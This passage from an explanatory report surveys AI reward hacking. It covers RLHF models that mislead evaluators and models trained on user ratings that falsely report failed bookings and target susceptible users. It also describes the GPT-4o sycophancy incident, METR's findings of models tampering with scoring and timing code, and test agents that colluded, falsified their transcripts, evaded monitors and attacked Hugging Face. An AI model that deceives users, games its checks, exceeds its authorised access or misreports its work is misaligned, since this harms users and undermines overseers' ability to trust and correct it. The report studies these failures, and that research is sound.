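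The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models as the untrained ones. The readers used their full three minutes with both, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code so tangled that the students had to rely on their tests, which the code often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the official tests, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's version.

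### Stories without their endings

A later check cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. When the researchers repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

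Usually, neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, so training could do little except make the model's arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it.

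Their results do not quite show that the missing text was the only cause of the original reward hacking, as they claim. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the specialised reward model.

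In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team say that many companies also shorten texts and that real judges cannot check long documents in a few minutes. The point about hurried annotators is fair, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning the missing text. Its reading results are better evidence about what happens when the judge cannot check an answer than about RLHF in general.

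The programming results are less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused the evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### A failed booking reported as a success

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users often tell a chatbot a great deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model might use this information. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training, and trained it on the approval of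 simulated users.

In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Before the next round, they updated the model on these examples using KTO, an algorithm that can learn from single ratings instead of comparisons.

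| Setting | What raised the user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drinking, gambling, theft or violence |
| Booking | No mention of an error that had stopped the booking | To say the booking had succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on actions | A good experience after a risky choice | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
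| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them they had their tickets. In one therapy conversation, the model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and advised her how to avoid notice.

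The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although it had mostly behaved well at the start and could discover them only through random variation in its replies. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Two users in a hundred

Few people in distress want a therapist to encourage their addiction, so Williams and colleagues gave only some of the therapy users this preference. The chatbot's notes described these susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent.

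Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why it would single them out. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. If a share $q$ of users are susceptible and the model cannot tell who they are, encouragement raises the average rating only if

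$$qg > (1-q)l.$$

With $q=0.02$, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. A model that can recognise the susceptible users gets the gain without the loss.

The model can also learn to target susceptible users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in the notes to which ones was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red, and learned this faster than it had learned to use notes about gullibility.

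The researchers also removed every difference between the opening messages of susceptible users and those of other users, so the model had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

Developers could easily miss such selective behaviour. When 2 percent of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

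### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding examples from safety datasets to every round of training. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so it could have given developers false confidence.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

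In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this behaviour, even though it could see the booking error and had been told that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. Uesato and colleagues' agent had evaded its detector in a similar way.

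In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned from the remaining borderline ones to produce harmful replies.

The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy talk to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, much as Hu and colleagues' coding agents presented their tampering as legitimate. This is weak evidence about the model's aims, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its reply, and the prompt strongly pressed the model to explain its motives.

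### Would real users do the same?

No real users took part in these experiments. The booking software failed every time, which gave the model much more practice at hiding errors than a working service would. In the advice setting, harmful choices always led to good experiences, at least for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful replies would be enough to produce the effect.

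The 2 percent experiment supports this argument only partly, because a language model with a fixed prompt also simulated the susceptible users. Real susceptible users may approve of bad advice less consistently, or be harder to tell apart from other users. However, the researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as training algorithms improve.

Both 2024 experiments used models that are now old and small, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Cheng and colleagues later found that real people prefer a milder form of the flattery that the simulated users rewarded, which makes the underlying concern more credible. That finding does not show that a current model trained on real users would single out the susceptible ones.

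### Changing what the user wants

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment wanted to find the right answer, and the model misled them about which answer was right. An AI system could also change what people want, and they might then sincerely approve of the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a reward function $R_{\theta_t}$, where $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time $t$. The AI's actions can change $\theta_t$.

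In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this now and values each such action at −100, but after becoming one he would value each at 100. The table gives the total reward for showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Who judges the actions | Formula | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | −100 | −300 |
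| Bob as he is when each action occurs | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | −100 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | 100 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to having a person judge at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Recommendation systems that maximise total engagement are closer to having the person judge each action as it occurs.

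Training an agent to look only one step ahead does not remove its incentive to influence the person who supplies the score, because that person judges even a single step after it may have influenced them. A short horizon can also make matters worse. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but reduces their trust later, so a system that ignores the future will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

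Letting the original Bob judge everything resembles the remedy in which an agent scores the future with its current reward function, and it has a similar drawback. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the AI would gain by keeping him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. The strictest rule permits a policy only if every version of the person that could result would prefer that policy to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule permits the AI only to do nothing.

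There is some evidence that chatbots change their users, though less drastically. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who talked to the flattering AI afterwards rated themselves as 25 percent more in the right than the other group did, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants answered right after a single conversation, so the effect may have faded later.

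*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied similar effects on users' judgement. If its title is accurate, a person could learn to distrust a flattering answer and still be swayed by it. The effect reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) would matter more for training, because people may rate chatbots more highly once chatbots have made human company less satisfying to them.

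### Gaming the judgement or tampering with the judge

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour in all four of their settings "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values, although they accept that the same mathematics could describe both. Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" more broadly. The table separates the cases by what the agent does to the person's judgement.

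| Case | What the agent does | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing wrong answers | Exploits the evaluator's limited time and knowledge | Gaming |
| Agreement in therapy talk and politics | Exploits a wish the user already has | Gaming |
| A false report of a booking | Gives the user false information about what happened | Gaming, but close to input tampering |
| Encouraging a risky choice | Changes the user's experience, and so later ratings | Borderline |
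| Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Changes the preferences he judges by | Feedback tampering |

The false booking is like a picture of a diamond taped to a camera, because the user's judgement is sound but the information is false. Developers could detect it by comparing the user's rating with the airline's records. Asking Bob only after the AI had changed his preference would not reveal the influence, because he would sincerely approve each time. Developers would need to know what he wanted before, and would still have to decide whether that earlier preference should count for more.

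## Incidents: a flattering assistant and agents that disturbed their own evaluations

Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users, and within a few rounds it was encouraging their bad habits. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on the approval of real users. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

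### An extra signal from users

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the total reward is

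$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{other}} + w\,R_{\text{users}},$$

and a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the other signals but 0.5 higher with users. The flattering answer earns more in total once $0.5w > 0.4(1-w)$, which happens when $w$ passes about 0.44. Below that weight, training favours frankness, and above it, flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

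OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

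Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But the test measured the thumbs-up rate, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. The test was therefore not an independent measure of quality, because OpenAI could expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. Their opinions were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent measure. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

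By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

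In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people grow tired of flattery, but it could backfire if an assistant gradually changes what satisfies them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a user named Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories an AI had shown him.

### Did the model change its users?

The known facts are consistent with a model that had learned what people already liked. OpenAI finished training the update before releasing it, so the public's reaction could not have shaped it, and most users had it for only a few days. On this reading, the model was gaming ratings that were sincere but a poor guide to good advice.

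The ratings used in training came from people who were already using ChatGPT, and earlier versions could have changed what those people approved of. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were in the right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* was a response to a *New York Times* article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot. Such cases may show that chatbots influence users, but they don't show that this influence raised the model's ratings.

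To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI could randomly assign some users a flattering version and others a plain version for several weeks, then ask both groups to rate the same answers. If the first group rated flattering answers higher than the second group did, the model would have made its users like flattery more. Comparing each group's ratings of its own assistant would not be enough, because the two groups would be judging different answers. OpenAI doesn't mention a randomized test like this in either of its accounts.

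Memory is worth testing separately. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Memory also gives a model the kind of personal clues that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify susceptible users.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a fault that came to light that year, in which an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train later models, which also mentioned creatures excessively. Users are more likely to overlook flattery than goblins because flattery tends to please them.

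### Altered timers and scoring code

The evaluation organisation METR was looking for measurement problems, unlike GPT-4o's users, who did not know they were part of one. In June 2025 it published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code and interfered with the code that timed their programs, so that slow programs looked fast.

OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code on RE-Bench, which probably explains much of the difference.

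METR also tried asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer had likely intended. In the results that MIRI reproduces, the cheating rate was 95 percent with this request and 80 percent with the original prompt. The increase may have been chance, but the request did not stop the cheating.

These figures describe models from early and mid 2025. Some later models respond much better to instructions. In Ghosh's experiment, a one-sentence instruction nearly ended Claude Sonnet 5.5's special-casing. But cheating continued, and a year after its first report, METR found a model that cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities.

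### One model, three time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability in a single number called the 50 percent time horizon. It gives the model software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours, and records how often the model succeeds. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

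Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $b$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

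Suppose the model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. The table shows its success rate on this imaginary task under three ways of counting the cheats, beside METR's real horizon estimates from the whole set of tasks.

| How detected cheating counts | Success rate in the example | Estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
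|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

On these results alone, the example model's horizon would be below, at or above 16 hours, depending only on how cheating is treated.

METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. The lowest follows its standard method, which counts every detected cheat as a failure. This may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Undetected cheats count as successes in all three estimates, which pushes them up.

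The highest estimate counts work the model did not do, and it is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The middle estimate excludes the cheating, but doing so removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. Its confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. Because cheating had spoiled its own measurement, METR had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating.

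METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection, in which case a low rate of detected cheating would not be reassuring.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. In one of the added tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A model cannot pass a task like this by editing a test file, but it might learn to impress its judges, as Wen and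 colleagues' programming model did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR could discard GPT-5.6 Sol's suspicious runs because the damage stayed inside the evaluation. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and return a "flag", which is data that proves it got in.

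ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these unsolved tasks as a substantial contributor to the agents' activity. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 percent came from this set.

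The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, covers what happened next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

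### A check that did not exist

Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Their account revised a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test.

After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, agents concluded that a correct flag would not be enough, because the scorer would also check the transcript and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. So they tried to make their flags seem legitimate by swapping the target program for an easier one, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading.

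OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

In causal theory's terms, the agents had no incentive to falsify their transcripts, because an accurate diagram of the evaluation would have no path from the transcript to the score. They acted as they did because they mistakenly believed that such a path existed. Ashton's dog also interfered with an instrument for no benefit, but these agents could explain in writing why they expected one. Designers who remove an incentive to tamper may therefore also need to make sure the agent knows it is gone.

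Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. According to OpenAI, a few declined, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. This mixture of behaviour does not fit an agent that cares only about its own reward, though training could have produced a tendency to help other agents.

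OpenAI says training may have contributed in other ways too. In a training run that helped to produce the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. One agent was asked to recreate a software package but copied the original instead, and it received a high reward. Turner and his critics agree on this process, in which training strengthens whatever came before a high score. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose.

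### The price of getting caught

The July test's scoring rule may have encouraged persistence. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports on an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating.

Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point and works with probability $p$. An agent that gets caught loses $k$ points, and one that admits failure earns $h$. Cheating pays on average if

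$$p-(1-p)k > h.$$

Under the July rule, as Knox describes it, $k$ and $h$ were both 0, so any chance of success made cheating worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, cheating would have to work more than half the time to be worthwhile. If admitting failure also earned half a point, cheating would have to work more than three quarters of the time.

This was an evaluation, so the agents were not being trained on its grades. The rule could still have mattered if OpenAI used similar grading in training, or if the agents were trying to score well anyway. Knox thinks the rule was probably one of the causes. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which amounts to raising $h$.

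### Missed warnings and new monitors

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team fixed the affected system, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, and evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

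Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. It locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or evaluation.

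When OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This seems promising, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay is a weak test of how well the system would catch something new.

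A real case in September is better evidence. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one detected case, and OpenAI's figures would not include undetected ones.

OpenAI also designed and ran its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. But Phan and colleagues caught Astra cheating on many tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, so this result does not mean that it had stopped cheating in general.

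### When the developer writes the report

Incident reports can show that a behaviour occurs. After July 2026, for example, there was no reasonable doubt that agents under test would work together against a scorer, or attack an outside company in the process. But estimating how often this happens requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity and how many cases went unnoticed, which incident reports can't show.

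OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were a small minority. Among agents that had already used the message board for at least four hours, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack. These figures can't be used to predict what an ordinary ChatGPT user will encounter, because the agents faced tasks that were often impossible and ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

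Financiarul notes that the press has counted more than 100 incidents in which agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, so what happened in July was not unique. But the total depends on how closely companies watch their agents and what they choose to disclose, so a rising count could mean worse behaviour or better monitoring.

Much of the evidence also comes from the company that built the system. This is a form of self-reporting, because the developer holds the data and decides what to publish. OpenAI's admissions that it overruled its testers on GPT-4o and missed warnings in May deserve more trust, because it had little to gain from making them. Its claims that new monitors work and newer models behave better support its case for continuing, so they need outside confirmation more.

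Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists several changes that OpenAI made to its account of the attack, including a later acknowledgement that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are not a failure of public reporting, as silent changes would be, because they let readers see what the company knew and when.

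Outside investigators are more independent, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. This scope excluded most of the earlier activity in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

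METR took no payment, so it was in a better position than the Gujarat auditors whose income came from the plants they inspected. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

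The investigators' evidence was also hard to check. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in the time available. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had altered part of the record of their own actions. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents ran on. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a malicious act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

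Using newer models as investigators may not solve this. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with a safety report. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the report's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their own work. In some tests, the new Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.
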